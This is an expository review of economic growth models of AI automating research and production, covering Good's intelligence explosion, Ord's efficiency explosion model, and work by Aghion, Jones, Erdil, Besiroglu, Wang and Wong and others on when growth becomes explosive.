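### Good's argument and its missing premise

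The idea that AI could carry out its own development is older than the growth models that use it. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that people would then no longer need to work. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better ones. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

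Good's premises imply that the machine could build a better successor, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose the first successor adds 10 per cent of the original machine's ability, the next adds 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine then builds a better one, but none is more than 20 per cent better than the original. An explosion can happen only if the gains don't shrink too quickly, so the argument needs a premise about diminishing returns.

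The central question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how large the returns are to using AI to improve AI. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows or dies out depending on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If better performance requires exponentially more computing power, millions of AI systems as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might achieve only slightly more than one, and progress dies out. With somewhat higher returns, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. With much higher returns, AI improves rapidly by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories.

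The argument for an intelligence explosion draws on human evolution, which did not take exponentially more time to produce each large gain in mental ability. This is weak evidence about software, because evolution and engineering produce improvements in very different ways. Yudkowsky called for formal models of the returns to self-improvement, and the idea production function is one.

### When AI is the research workforce

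Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how recent models turn Good's argument into an equation. They replace the number of human researchers with

R = C × A

where C is compute, the computing power that runs AI researchers, and A is now the efficiency of AI software. If a new algorithm halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, A doubles and the same computers can run twice as many of them. Putting C × A into the idea production function gives

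dA/dt = c × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = c × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

where dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises and c is still a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = c × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Higher efficiency adds AI researchers, which raises growth in proportion to A^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which lowers growth in proportion to A^β. With fixed compute, growth therefore fades if λ is smaller than β, stays constant if they are equal, and explodes if λ is larger. If the returns to research are written as r = λ/β, the boundary is r = 1. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also equals 1 when λ = β.

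This condition is much weaker than the one for human researchers. A constant number of people can sustain constant growth only if β is 0, whereas AI researchers can sustain it as long as β is no higher than λ, because each gain in efficiency also enlarges their workforce. Ord mentions a similar loop in Michael Kremer's 1993 model of very long-run history, in which population and technology raised each other's growth.

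Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 1, this factor is about 0.87 if β = 0.8 and about 1.19 if β = 1.25. In the table, λ is 1, compute is fixed and the first doubling takes one year.

| β | r | Second doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | Efficiency after 5 years (start = 1) | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
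| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 183 | Infinite after 7.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 32 | Doubles every year for ever |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 years | 4.8 years | 14 | Growth fades slowly |
| 3.1 | 0.32 | 4.3 years | about 490,000 years | 3.9 | Growth fades quickly |

The figure of 7.7 years is the sum of all the doubling times (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + ...). The last row uses a value close to Jones's estimate for the whole US economy, which may not apply to AI software. If it did, growth would fade even if AI replaced every researcher.

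Computer scientists made this kind of calculation long before economists. Ord describes an example from Ray Solomonoff (1985), who supposed that AI takes over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI then thinks twice as fast and needs one year for the next doubling, then six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This is the case λ = 1 and β = 0, in which improvements never get harder to find. With the same first doubling, speed would become infinite after about 15 years if β = 0.8, and would never become infinite if β = 1.25.

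The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.08, r is also 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.986 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, efficiency becomes infinite after 73 years instead of 7.7. Estimates that give only the ratio of λ to β, such as those by Bloom and colleagues, could therefore show that progress will accelerate but give almost no indication of how quickly.

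Growth is constant only if r is exactly 1, but a small departure from 1 again takes a long time to change the growth rate much. If λ = 1, β = 1.01 and the first doubling takes a year, it takes 144 years for the doubling time to reach two years.

### How long each improvement takes

In the equation, every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, a new AI system can't contribute until it has been trained and tested. Ord calls the time one loop takes the generation time, and proves that it determines whether efficiency can become infinite at a finite date.

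Efficiency can become infinite in a finite period only if infinitely many generations fit into that period. For example, if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. The total gain must also grow without limit, but the gain from each generation doesn't have to increase. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, even one second, efficiency remains finite at every date, no matter how much each generation adds.

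The case β = 0.8 shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a new generation appears once a year and the first one doubles efficiency. The equation for each step is then

A(next year) = A + A^1.2

With a minimum generation time, efficiency reaches about 5,200 after eight years and about 300,000 after ten, whereas the continuous equation gives infinity after 7.7 years. Growth still accelerates, but efficiency stays finite. Ord therefore warns against assuming that every rising growth rate means the equations break down at a finite date. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising in the same way, for example, the quantity would still be finite at every date.

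Ord suggests that generation times range from decades for a new method of making chips, to months for better training methods, to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

In a scenario Ord considers particularly plausible, growth accelerates as AI takes over research and generations get shorter. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth continues at a high constant rate. Eventually, efficiency levels off near a ceiling, which might come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data.

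The phase of constant growth depends on Ord's explicit assumption that each generation improves efficiency by the same percentage, which is again the knife-edge case r = 1. If r is below 1, the percentage gain shrinks with each generation, and growth begins to slow as soon as generations stop getting shorter.

### Growth from rising compute

If r is below 1, growth can last only if another input keeps increasing. That input is population when the researchers are human, and it can be compute when they are AI.

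Suppose compute grows at a constant rate gC. On a balanced growth path C^λ × A^(λ−β) has to stay constant, as R^λ × A^(−β) did with human researchers. Its growth rate is therefore zero:

λ·gC − (β − λ)g = 0, and so g = λ·gC/(β − λ)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by β gives

g = r·gC/(1 − r)

If compute grows by 10 per cent a year, efficiency grows by 40 per cent a year at r = 0.8, by 10 per cent at r = 0.5 and by just under 5 per cent at r = 0.32. The amount of AI labour, C × A, grows at the sum of the two rates, or 50 per cent a year at r = 0.8.

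The formula adds up the efficiency gains from each round of the loop. One per cent more compute means 1 per cent more AI researchers, who eventually raise efficiency by r per cent. That gain is equivalent to adding another r per cent of researchers, who raise efficiency by a further r² per cent. The sum r + r² + r³ and so on equals r/(1 − r). With human researchers, only the first term applies, because better technology does not create more people in these models. At r = 0.8, a human workforce that grew by 10 per cent a year would raise efficiency by 8 per cent a year, compared with 40 per cent if compute for AI researchers grew at the same rate.

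Growth can therefore continue without human researchers even when ideas become harder to find so fast that r is below 1. It also no longer depends on r having one exact value, because any value between 0 and 1 gives a constant growth rate. But it requires compute to grow exponentially for ever. If compute stops growing and λ is 1, efficiency growth halves within ten years in each of the three examples and then keeps falling.

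This is still semi-endogenous growth, with computers in place of people. The substitution matters because an economy can build computers much faster than its population grows. But the formula takes the growth of compute as given and leaves out who pays for the computers. It also assumes that AI researchers need compute only to run, although they may also need a great deal of it for experiments.

At r = 1, rising compute produces growth that is faster than constant but not explosive. The growth rate, c × C^λ, increases exponentially, but efficiency remains finite at every date. Ord finds other equations with the same property, such as dA/dt = A × log(A), and argues that people have overlooked this kind of growth because they use models with a simple power of A. If r is above 1, growth is explosive even with fixed compute, and additional compute only brings forward the date when efficiency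 becomes infinite.

### More AI labour is not smarter AI

Ord cautions that the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. When A rises, the same computers do more research, but the AIs doing it don't become more capable. Good's argument, by contrast, was about machines that design more intelligent machines.

Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on increasing its intelligence and would presumably do so when that was more useful. This is a reasonable argument about the choice between two kinds of research, but efficiency could still grow more slowly than the model predicts if r is lower than assumed or efficiency reaches a ceiling.

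Even with unlimited efficiency, AI might still lack some abilities. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord notes that more computing power may not help as much where there is no clear way to judge the result. An economy with an enormous supply of AI labour could therefore still lack abilities that some of its research requires.

A model of intelligence itself would need a scale for measuring it, and there is no agreed scale. For example, the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but the ratings are logarithmic, so the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The same progress has a constant growth rate when measured by odds and a falling growth rate when measured by ratings. Since β describes how the growth rate changes as A rises, its value also depends on the scale. Efficiency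 avoids much of this problem because it has a natural unit, the amount of work that a given amount of compute can do.

Whether a measure of progress becomes infinite can depend on the scale used. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, but on a scale of reliability the system has only reached 100 per cent. It could still be unable to do harder tasks.

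### AI as an input to its own production

Jackson and Kanik's (2026) model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* includes goods, wages and prices, which the efficiency model lacks. An extension of their model has a different kind of loop, in which AI firms use AI to replace some of the workers who produce it.

The model has three groups of workers. AI can perfectly replace the first group, who can work either in AI production or in the production of final goods. Builders, such as software architects, can also work in both sectors, but AI cannot replace them. Everyone else works only in final production and uses AI without competing against it. In one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, the groups are equally large and the two production equations are

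AI = P × (replaceable workers + AI)^(1/2) × (builders)^(1/2)

final output = (replaceable workers + AI)^(1/3) × (builders)^(1/3) × (other workers)^(1/3)

where P is the productivity of AI production. The baseline model leaves AI out of the first equation, so only people make AI.

Firms begin to use AI when P reaches 2. In the baseline, by the time P reaches about 3.5, AI has replaced every replaceable worker in final production, and all these workers now help to produce AI. With nobody left to replace, spending on AI stays at one third of output, and each further 1 per cent rise in P raises output by one third of 1 per cent. Output therefore keeps rising with P and only the strength of the effect levels off, although Jackson and Kanik say in one caption that the baseline "stagnates".

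If AI is also an input to AI production, AI can keep replacing labour within the AI sector. AI sales then keep rising relative to final output, and so does the effect of P on output. In this example, the equations imply that this effect has a limit of two thirds, twice the baseline effect. A 1 per cent rise in P directly makes AI 1 per cent cheaper to produce. Once AI makes up half the cost of producing AI, the lower price reduces that cost by another half per cent, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. This feedback therefore doubles the effect of P on output but does not make growth explosive.

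The next table compares the two versions at P = 20, ten times the level at which firms begin to use AI. The figures follow from the two equations and are multiples of the values before anyone used AI.

| | Only people make AI | People and AI make AI |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Wage of replaceable workers | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Wage of builders | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Wage of other workers | 2.0 | 2.9 |

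The extra growth comes with much greater inequality. As long as firms use both AI and replaceable workers for the same tasks, the workers' wage must equal the price of AI. In the baseline, this competition ends when AI has taken over the workers' tasks in final production. AI firms still need these workers, and their wage starts to rise with output again. When AI can also replace them in AI production, the competition never ends and their wage falls towards zero. Builders earn three times as much as replaceable workers in the baseline, but 100 times as much in the version with the loop, where the ratio increases without limit as P rises.

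This version also requires labour to develop AI. At P = 20, about half of all builders work in the AI sector, compared with a third in the baseline. The scarcity of builders also limits how much AI the loop can produce. If AI production needed no builders, each unit of AI could produce P new units, and the supply of AI would have no limit once P exceeded 1.

Jackson and Kanik attribute the continued growth to AI's "self-improving nature", but they assume the improvement. They choose values for P and calculate the resulting output and wages. No equation determines how P changes over time, so they compare economies with better and worse AI production without explaining how one becomes the other. If P stopped rising, output would stop rising too. The loop makes AI cheaper to produce, whereas in the efficiency model AI does the research that makes AI better.

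Jackson and Kanik do not consider an economy with both loops, but one could exist. Suppose a fixed share of AI output does the research that raises P, according to the idea production function. In the example, the quantity of AI eventually grows in proportion to P², because higher productivity also provides more AI for making AI. The growth rate of P is then proportional to P^(2λ−β), so growth becomes explosive when r exceeds one half instead of 1. With r = 0.8, growth would fade if AI only did research, but would accelerate with both loops.

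## Automated research paid for out of economic output

The efficiency model takes the supply of compute as given, but in a real economy the money for computers comes from economic output. This creates another loop, in which machines do research, better technology raises output, and part of the extra output buys more machines for research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out how much growth this loop can produce. The answer depends on automation in the rest of the economy as well as in research, because the output that pays for the machines still takes labour to produce.

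### Machines in the research process

Aghion and colleagues divide research into many small tasks, such as sequencing genomes, searching for data and solving equations. People do each task until someone automates it, and then machines do it. The machines are capital, which the economy can accumulate by investing output.

How much automation helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is above one, machines can make up for missing researchers, and growth becomes explosive under fairly general conditions. If it is exactly one, automating more tasks permanently raises the growth rate. If it is below one, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress, and a single round of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, unless β = 0. Aghion and colleagues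 consider an elasticity below one the most natural case, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that such scarce tasks would slow any acceleration.

Even then, a constant number of researchers can sustain growth if automation never stops. Suppose the elasticity and β are both 0.5, and machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as increasing their number by 2 per cent a year. Technology then grows by 4 per cent a year, even though people's share of the work shrinks towards zero.

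This requires capital to grow faster than the effective number of researchers. In this version of the model only labour produces goods, so with a constant population, output and capital grow at the same rate as technology. If β is above 1, capital grows too slowly, so machines become the scarce input in research and growth fades. At β = 3.1, endless automation therefore can't make up for a constant population.

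### The loop from output to research

The calculation is simplest when the elasticity is exactly one. Aghion and colleagues then describe the economy with two equations, which in this notation are

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

g = c × K^γ × S^(1−γ) × A^(−β)

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and S is the number of researchers. The exponent α is machines' share of production tasks, and γ is their share of research tasks. The returns to parallel research, λ, are 1.

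Suppose that L and S are constant and the economy invests a fixed share of its output. Capital then ends up roughly proportional to output, so

K ∝ A × K^α, and so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With 1 − α = 0.6, technology that is 1 per cent better eventually leads to 1.67 per cent more capital, because the extra output buys machines that produce still more output. Putting this into the second equation gives

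g ∝ A^(γ/(1−α) − β)

Growth explodes if the exponent is above zero, which means that

γ > β × (1 − α)

If the two sides are equal, growth is constant. If γ is smaller, growth fades.

Aghion and colleagues emphasise that growth can explode while people still do much of the work. If machines do half the tasks in both research and production and β is 0.5, the threshold for γ is only 0.25, so growth explodes. But this result needs a low β. At β = 3.1 and 1 − α = 0.6, the threshold is 1.86, and γ can't exceed 1, so even fully automated research would not produce an explosion. For other values of λ, fully automated research produces one if r is above 1 − α, which is 0.6 in this example.

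The derivation is not quite a proof, because capital falls behind output when growth accelerates. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, credits Philip Trammell with finding an error in the original proof and supplying a correct one. The paper also presents a more elegant proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

One way to see that the condition is right is to choose a number q between β and γ/(1−α) and ignore the wear of machines. Multiplying the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of capital to the power q gives a result proportional to

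A^(q−β) × K^(γ−q(1−α))

Because both exponents are positive, the two growth rates taken together rise as technology and capital rise, fast enough for the equations to reach infinity at a finite date.

### What automating research alone achieves

Now let the population and the number of researchers grow at rate n. On a balanced growth path, capital grows at g/(1−α) + n. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if research input grows at βg:

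γ × (g/(1−α) + n) + (1−γ) × n = βg

and so

g = n / (β − γ/(1−α))

With β = 3.1, 1 − α = 0.6 and n = 1 per cent, technology grows by 0.32 per cent a year when people do all the research. It grows by 0.44 per cent when machines do half of it and by about 0.70 per cent when they do all of it. Moving from no automation to full automation shortens the time technology takes to double from about 215 years to about 100.

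Removing every person from research therefore roughly doubles long-run growth, but growth remains proportional to population growth because output pays for the machines and people still do 60 per cent of the work that produces it. If the population stops growing, technology growth still fades, although more slowly. Starting from 2 per cent a year, it halves in about 35 years, compared with 16 years when a constant number of people do the research.

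Trammell and Korinek, in the 2025 revision of their review, find a smaller effect. With r at one third, automating research raises technology growth from n/3 to n/2. The effect is smaller because output in their calculation is proportional to A × L, so better technology brings no additional gain through capital. In the model above, A multiplies the output of workers and machines together, which is how economists define total factor productivity. The estimate of β = 3.1 refers to total factor productivity, so the model above, with its larger effect, matches that estimate better.

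Automating research could also bring a large one-off gain that the long-run growth rate does not include. If the share of output spent on machines for fully automated research rises tenfold, technology eventually becomes about five times better than it otherwise would have been. Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth during this transition. They estimate that if AI matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. Spending on information-processing equipment was less than 2 per cent of American output, so it could still rise substantially. The virtual researchers could also work out how to automate production, in which case growth might never slow to the long-run rate.

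Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why automated research might do better than the record of human research suggests. A large AI system can share information internally much faster than a group of people can, which could raise λ. It might also consider larger combinations of existing ideas, which could lower β. The average ability of human researchers may have fallen as the profession grew, but anyone with enough computers can copy the most capable AI. They cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that r would be about 0.6 without this fall in ability, which is the threshold for an explosion when 1 − α = 0.6.

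Automated research could also raise growth less than the formula implies. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so the growth rate may have a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. Profits may also limit growth, because an inventor earns money from a better process only until someone improves on it. If improvements come ever faster, no one can recover the cost of making them. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe innovations with two steps, the first done by machines and the second by people. If the machines get faster, each innovation earns money for less time, so people invest less in the second step, and growth can slow or even stop.

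### When machines also produce the goods

Automating production raises α and so lowers the threshold for an explosion. The table shows the long-run growth rate of technology, again with β = 3.1 and n = 1 per cent.

| Share of production tasks done by people (1 − α) | People do all research | Machines do half | Machines do all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.32% | 0.44% | 0.70% |
| 0.4 | 0.32% | 0.54% | 1.67% |
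| 0.2 | 0.32% | 1.67% | Explosive |
| 0.1 | 0.32% | Explosive | Explosive |

In the first column, automating production has no effect on technology, because machines don't do research and extra output can't fund more research. Output per person still grows faster, at g/(1−α), since each improvement in technology leads to more capital.

If machines do all the research, growth explodes once people do less than about 32 per cent of production tasks, but the explosion can take centuries. If people do 30 per cent of production tasks, the population is constant and technology starts out growing by 1 per cent a year, the model reaches infinity after about 430 years. The explosion comes much sooner when people do only a small share of production.

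If people do no production tasks, the threshold for γ is zero, so any contribution of machines to research makes growth explosive, however quickly ideas become harder to find. This is because output becomes Y = A × K. Machines can build more machines without running short of workers, so capital grows exponentially even if technology stands still. Each improvement in technology raises the growth rate of capital, and more capital speeds up research.

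Aghion and colleagues show that growth would also accelerate if people still did all the research, though output would never become infinite. If output (Y) equals technology (A) times capital (K), then capital's growth rate, before subtracting wear, is the share of output invested times A. If technology grows by 0.32 per cent a year, this rate takes 215 years to double. The economy could still grow very fast from the beginning, because its initial growth rate depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines.

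Production also needs land and other natural resources, which investment can't easily increase. Trammell and Korinek put the share of output going to these resources below 5 per cent. If that share stays at 5 per cent after machines replace all workers, resources take the place of labour in the condition, and 1 − α is 0.05. At β = 3.1, growth then explodes if machines do more than about 16 per cent of research. The result changes if resources are hard to replace and take a growing share of output. Output would eventually depend on technology that uses resources more efficiently, and with r below 1, output growth would slow even if everything were automated.

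### AI as a tool for human researchers

The loop disappears if AI only makes human researchers more productive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) examines three ways of adding this kind of AI to the idea production function.

In the first, AI raises λ. For instance, it might identify dead ends so that large research teams waste less effort. The second has separate equations for AI and other technology, and progress in each makes researchers in the other more productive. In the third, AI helps researchers find and combine old ideas. More AI relative to other technology makes new ideas easier to find, which in effect lowers β.

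The table shows what the equations imply when ideas are hard enough to find in the second and third models.

| What AI does | Growing research workforce | Constant workforce | Shrinking workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises λ | Growth rate rises without limit | Constant growth if AI itself grows steadily | Growth fades |
| Helps other researchers and benefits from their work | Constant growth | Growth fades | Growth fades |
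| Lowers β | Constant growth | Growth fades | Growth fades |

Growth in the first row is constant because the model takes the progress of AI as given. The published formula for this growth rate also has two terms the wrong way round, so it implies faster growth when ideas are harder to find. Almeida and colleagues report negative growth rates for a shrinking population, but the flow of new ideas in their equations is always positive, so technology levels off and cannot decline.

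Almeida and colleagues' second model can also produce explosive growth. General technology and AI each have their own λ and β, and growth explodes when the product of the two βs is smaller than the product of the two λs. Almeida and colleagues set β to 3.1 for general technology and 0.4 for AI, and λ to 0.8 for both. The products are 1.24 and 0.64, so growth settles at a steady rate. If the research workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, general technology grows by 1.6 per cent and AI by 5.2 per cent. They find explosive growth, even with a shrinking population, if existing AI makes further AI easier to develop.

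These results are sensitive to the parameters. The values 3.1 and 0.4 come from Bloom and colleagues' estimates of the ratio of λ to β, so they should be used with λ = 1. Setting λ = 1 raises growth to 5.8 per cent for general technology and 17 per cent for AI. If, in addition, β for AI were 0.2, the figure Jones uses for chip density, growth would explode.

In the third model, the equation for AI determines the long-run growth rate of both kinds of technology. With λ = 0.1, β = 0.14 and population growth of 0.5 per cent, that rate is 0.36 per cent a year, far below the nearly 15 per cent that Almeida and colleagues calculate.

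Almeida and colleagues conclude that a growth explosion is "not imminent" because it requires specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values. The second model's sensitivity makes this less certain. The conclusion also applies only to AI that assists people, since they set aside AI that could replace all labour, which they describe as science fiction. Human researchers appear in every equation, and no output is spent on additional research.

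### The general argument from accumulable inputs

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers automated research paid for out of economic output. Its argument starts from the increasing returns in Romer's disk-drive example, in which doubling every input, including research, more than doubles output. Today's economies can't exploit these returns by investing, because they can't buy more people. AI that could replace people in all work would remove this obstacle. Economies could then use additional output to buy more of every important input, which would raise output more than proportionally.

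Erdil and Besiroglu write the returns to all accumulable inputs as d, so that doubling these inputs multiplies output by 2^d when technology is constant. Growth explodes if

r + d > 1

This is the earlier condition with research fully automated and d in place of α. With r = 0.32, d must exceed 0.68. If all inputs could be accumulated, d would be 1, so the argument allows for a considerable drag from land and other fixed inputs.

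They also show that growth could be very fast without technological progress if AI workers were cheap enough. At the hardware prices of the time, they estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000 if it needed as much computing power as a human brain. An economy that invested 20 per cent of its output could then grow by 30 per cent a year. This result depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. If an AI worker needed ten times as much, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, but hardware prices had been halving about every two and a half years.

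Erdil and Besiroglu define "explosive growth" as world output rising at least 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year. An economy could grow this fast for a decade and then slow down, so their forecast doesn't require growth to keep accelerating. They consider nine objections and estimate the probability that each would prevent such growth.

| Objection | Probability | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
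| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains would make lasting worldwide limits hard to maintain |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | The economy could still grow about a hundredfold |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | The last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
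| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Statistical agencies would adapt |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | AI workers could multiply without better technology |
| People prefer human services | 1–10% | These services are probably too small a part of the economy |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics limits production | 1–10% | The limits are still far away |

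If these objections were independent, the probability that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9 and 57 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are related, since very capable AI would help overcome several obstacles at once, so the objections are more likely to all fail together. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all work.

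The reply about land and energy implies a limit on how long such growth could last. Land is the tighter constraint, and people have built on only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. If output needed land in fixed proportion, it could grow less than a hundredfold, and at 30 per cent a year it would reach that limit within about 18 years.

Aghion and colleagues are more concerned about research itself. A machine may search for ideas faster than people can, but "it would not change what is in the pond". AI might also become extremely intelligent and still be unable to improve physical processes much, because laws of nature limit them. Both problems would make β in the explosion condition rise as technology advances, so an estimate of β from past research could be too low for the future.

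The condition also relies on the semi-endogenous explanation of past growth. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell worries that people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom study AI's long-term effects, rely on this explanation too heavily. The evidence that individual products get harder to improve also fits an economy in which entrepreneurs respond by switching to new ones, as long as the number of product lines grows with the population.

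In such models, technology may keep growing at a constant rate even after machines take over research. Trammell and Korinek show that automating production would still speed up growth. Once output is proportional to technology times capital (A × K), steady technological progress makes the growth rate of output rise exponentially. The growth rate would stay finite at every date, and its rise would not require population growth.

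## AI that learns from people or filters knowledge for them

AI may depend on people even if they don't build it or do the research tasks that machines can't. It might learn from the work people do in ordinary jobs, or it might condense existing knowledge for researchers, who then come up with the new ideas. Each case has a growth model. Neither model includes AI developers, but technology eventually stops advancing if too few people work in ordinary jobs in the first model, or in research in the second.

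### Workers as teachers

In the model that Wang and Wong (2025) present in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, AI improves as people use it in their jobs. The AI in the model by Gersbach and colleagues also improves through use, but its progress depends on a growing stock of blueprints. Here it depends on how many people have a job. AI's capability, A, grows at the rate

gA = μH − δ

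where H is the share of people in work, μ is the speed at which AI learns from them, and δ is the speed at which it deteriorates through errors, security failures and other faults.

Better AI makes every worker more productive, but it also gives firms more frequent opportunities to replace workers. At each opportunity, the firm and the worker renegotiate. If keeping the job is worth more to the two of them together than the replacement is worth to the firm, the worker stays at a lower wage. Otherwise AI replaces the worker, who needs time to find another job, so faster replacement means higher unemployment.

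Wang and Wong compare AI and employment to predators and prey. High employment helps AI learn, more capable AI replaces more workers, and AI then has fewer people to learn from. For some parameter values, AI and employment rise and fall in cycles before they stabilise.

### No AI, limited AI or unbounded AI

The model has three possible long-run outcomes.

| Outcome | Does AI replace workers? | Employment | AI capability |
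|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | Same as without AI | Shrinks towards zero |
| Limited AI | Yes | δ/μ | Constant |
| Unbounded AI | No | Same as without AI, or slightly higher | Grows at μH − δ |

In the limited outcome, AI replaces workers until learning just offsets deterioration. This happens when μH = δ, so employment is δ/μ. If AI learns faster or makes fewer errors, it becomes more capable, but fewer people have jobs.

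AI can grow without bound only if it learns faster than it deteriorates when employment is at its normal level, and if firms prefer to keep their workers at a lower wage. Productivity can then grow forever, and because this makes jobs more valuable, firms may create slightly more of them.

For some parameter values, both the limited and the unbounded outcome are possible, and which one occurs depends on what firms expect. If firms expect fast growth, they keep their workers, AI learns quickly and the expected growth occurs. If they expect slow growth, they replace workers and AI stops improving.

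### What the American figures imply

For the United States, Wang and Wong set μ to 0.632 and δ to 0.462 per year. These values lead to the limited outcome. Employment falls from 95 to 73 per cent, and half of the loss occurs in the first five years. AI becomes about four times as capable, and output per worker rises to 4.7 times its initial level. The parameters imply that the average job eventually lasts about six months, compared with almost five years before AI.

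Unbounded AI is impossible with these figures because replacing a worker is too profitable. Replacement is worth nearly two years of the job's output to the firm, whereas the firm and worker together gain only about a third of a year's output by staying together. This comparison depends on the cost of the AI and on how the firm and worker divide the gains from a job. With an equal split, unbounded AI requires that replacing a worker cost at least 83 per cent of what the job produces. If the firm gets 90 per cent of the gains, the minimum cost is about 30 per cent. If it gets 95 per cent, unbounded AI is possible even if replacement costs nothing, because workers have so little to gain from another job that they accept large wage cuts.

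The calibration sets the cost of running a job without a worker at 0.43 per cent, which is American firms' spending on generative AI divided by their sales. Most of that spending probably didn't replace anyone, so the figure is a poor guide to that cost.

The values for learning and deterioration are even less reliable. In machine learning, the "learning rate" sets how much each training step changes a model. Wang and Wong take a common value, 0.001, and treat it as a gain in capability of 0.1 per cent for every hour of use. They cite a range from 0.0001 to 0.01. At the lower end AI would die out, and at the upper end employment, given by δ/μ, would be 7 per cent. For deterioration, they assume that AI loses half its capability every 18 months, a figure taken from Moore's law, which describes how fast computer chips improve.

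They also report that the model matches a Goldman Sachs forecast of 7 per cent growth, but Goldman Sachs forecast a total gain of 7 per cent in world output over ten years. Output per worker in the model grows by about 7 per cent a year and doubles in ten years. The 73 per cent employment figure therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a usable forecast.

### Growth with fewer teachers

Even unbounded AI keeps improving only if most people stay in work. At the calibrated rates, its capability would grow by about 14 per cent a year with 95 per cent employment and by 7.5 per cent with 85 per cent, but would shrink if employment fell below 73 per cent. With nobody in work, its capability would halve every 18 months, whereas in the model by Gersbach and colleagues AI merely stops improving when applied research ends.

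This result depends on deterioration. If δ were zero, AI could keep improving while it replaced almost all workers. Employment would fall towards zero in proportion to 1/A, so the remaining workers would add the same amount to AI's capability each year. Capability would rise linearly, and its growth rate would fall towards zero. The right value of δ could be much lower than 0.462 because a finished AI model doesn't wear out like a machine, although its knowledge becomes outdated.

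Unbounded growth also requires that learning never get harder as AI improves. If the learning term shrinks in proportion to A^(−β), where A is AI capability, this means β = 0, a knife-edge case. Starting from the calibrated rates and 95 per cent employment, AI stops improving at 3.7 times its initial capability if β = 0.2, and at 1.09 times if β = 3.1. It reaches this ceiling because the gains from learning eventually only replace what AI loses.

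Workers receive nothing for improving the AI that other firms will use, so the market provides too few jobs. Wang and Wong recommend subsidising jobs at risk of replacement, and calculate that this would raise well-being by 27 per cent at first and 52 per cent after two decades. These figures depend on the same doubtful parameters, but the argument for some subsidy holds whenever people are not paid for what AI learns from them.

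### Researchers as readers

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) reverse the relationship. AI reads the existing stock of knowledge and condenses it, and people combine what is left into new ideas. The amount that reaches researchers is

x = N/A

where N is the stock of knowledge and A is the level of AI. If AI doubles and the stock stays the same, researchers have half as much to read.

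People can absorb only so much information, so a shorter summary from an AI leaves them more time and attention for creative work. But the summary may also leave out something that would have proved useful. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves designed for space shuttle runways, which engineers later used on highways to reduce accidents on wet roads. A specialised AI tool in a road-building company might have discarded the runway research as irrelevant.

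The model combines the two effects in one formula:

research productivity = F × exp(a·ln(x/x₀) − b·(ln(x/x₀))²)

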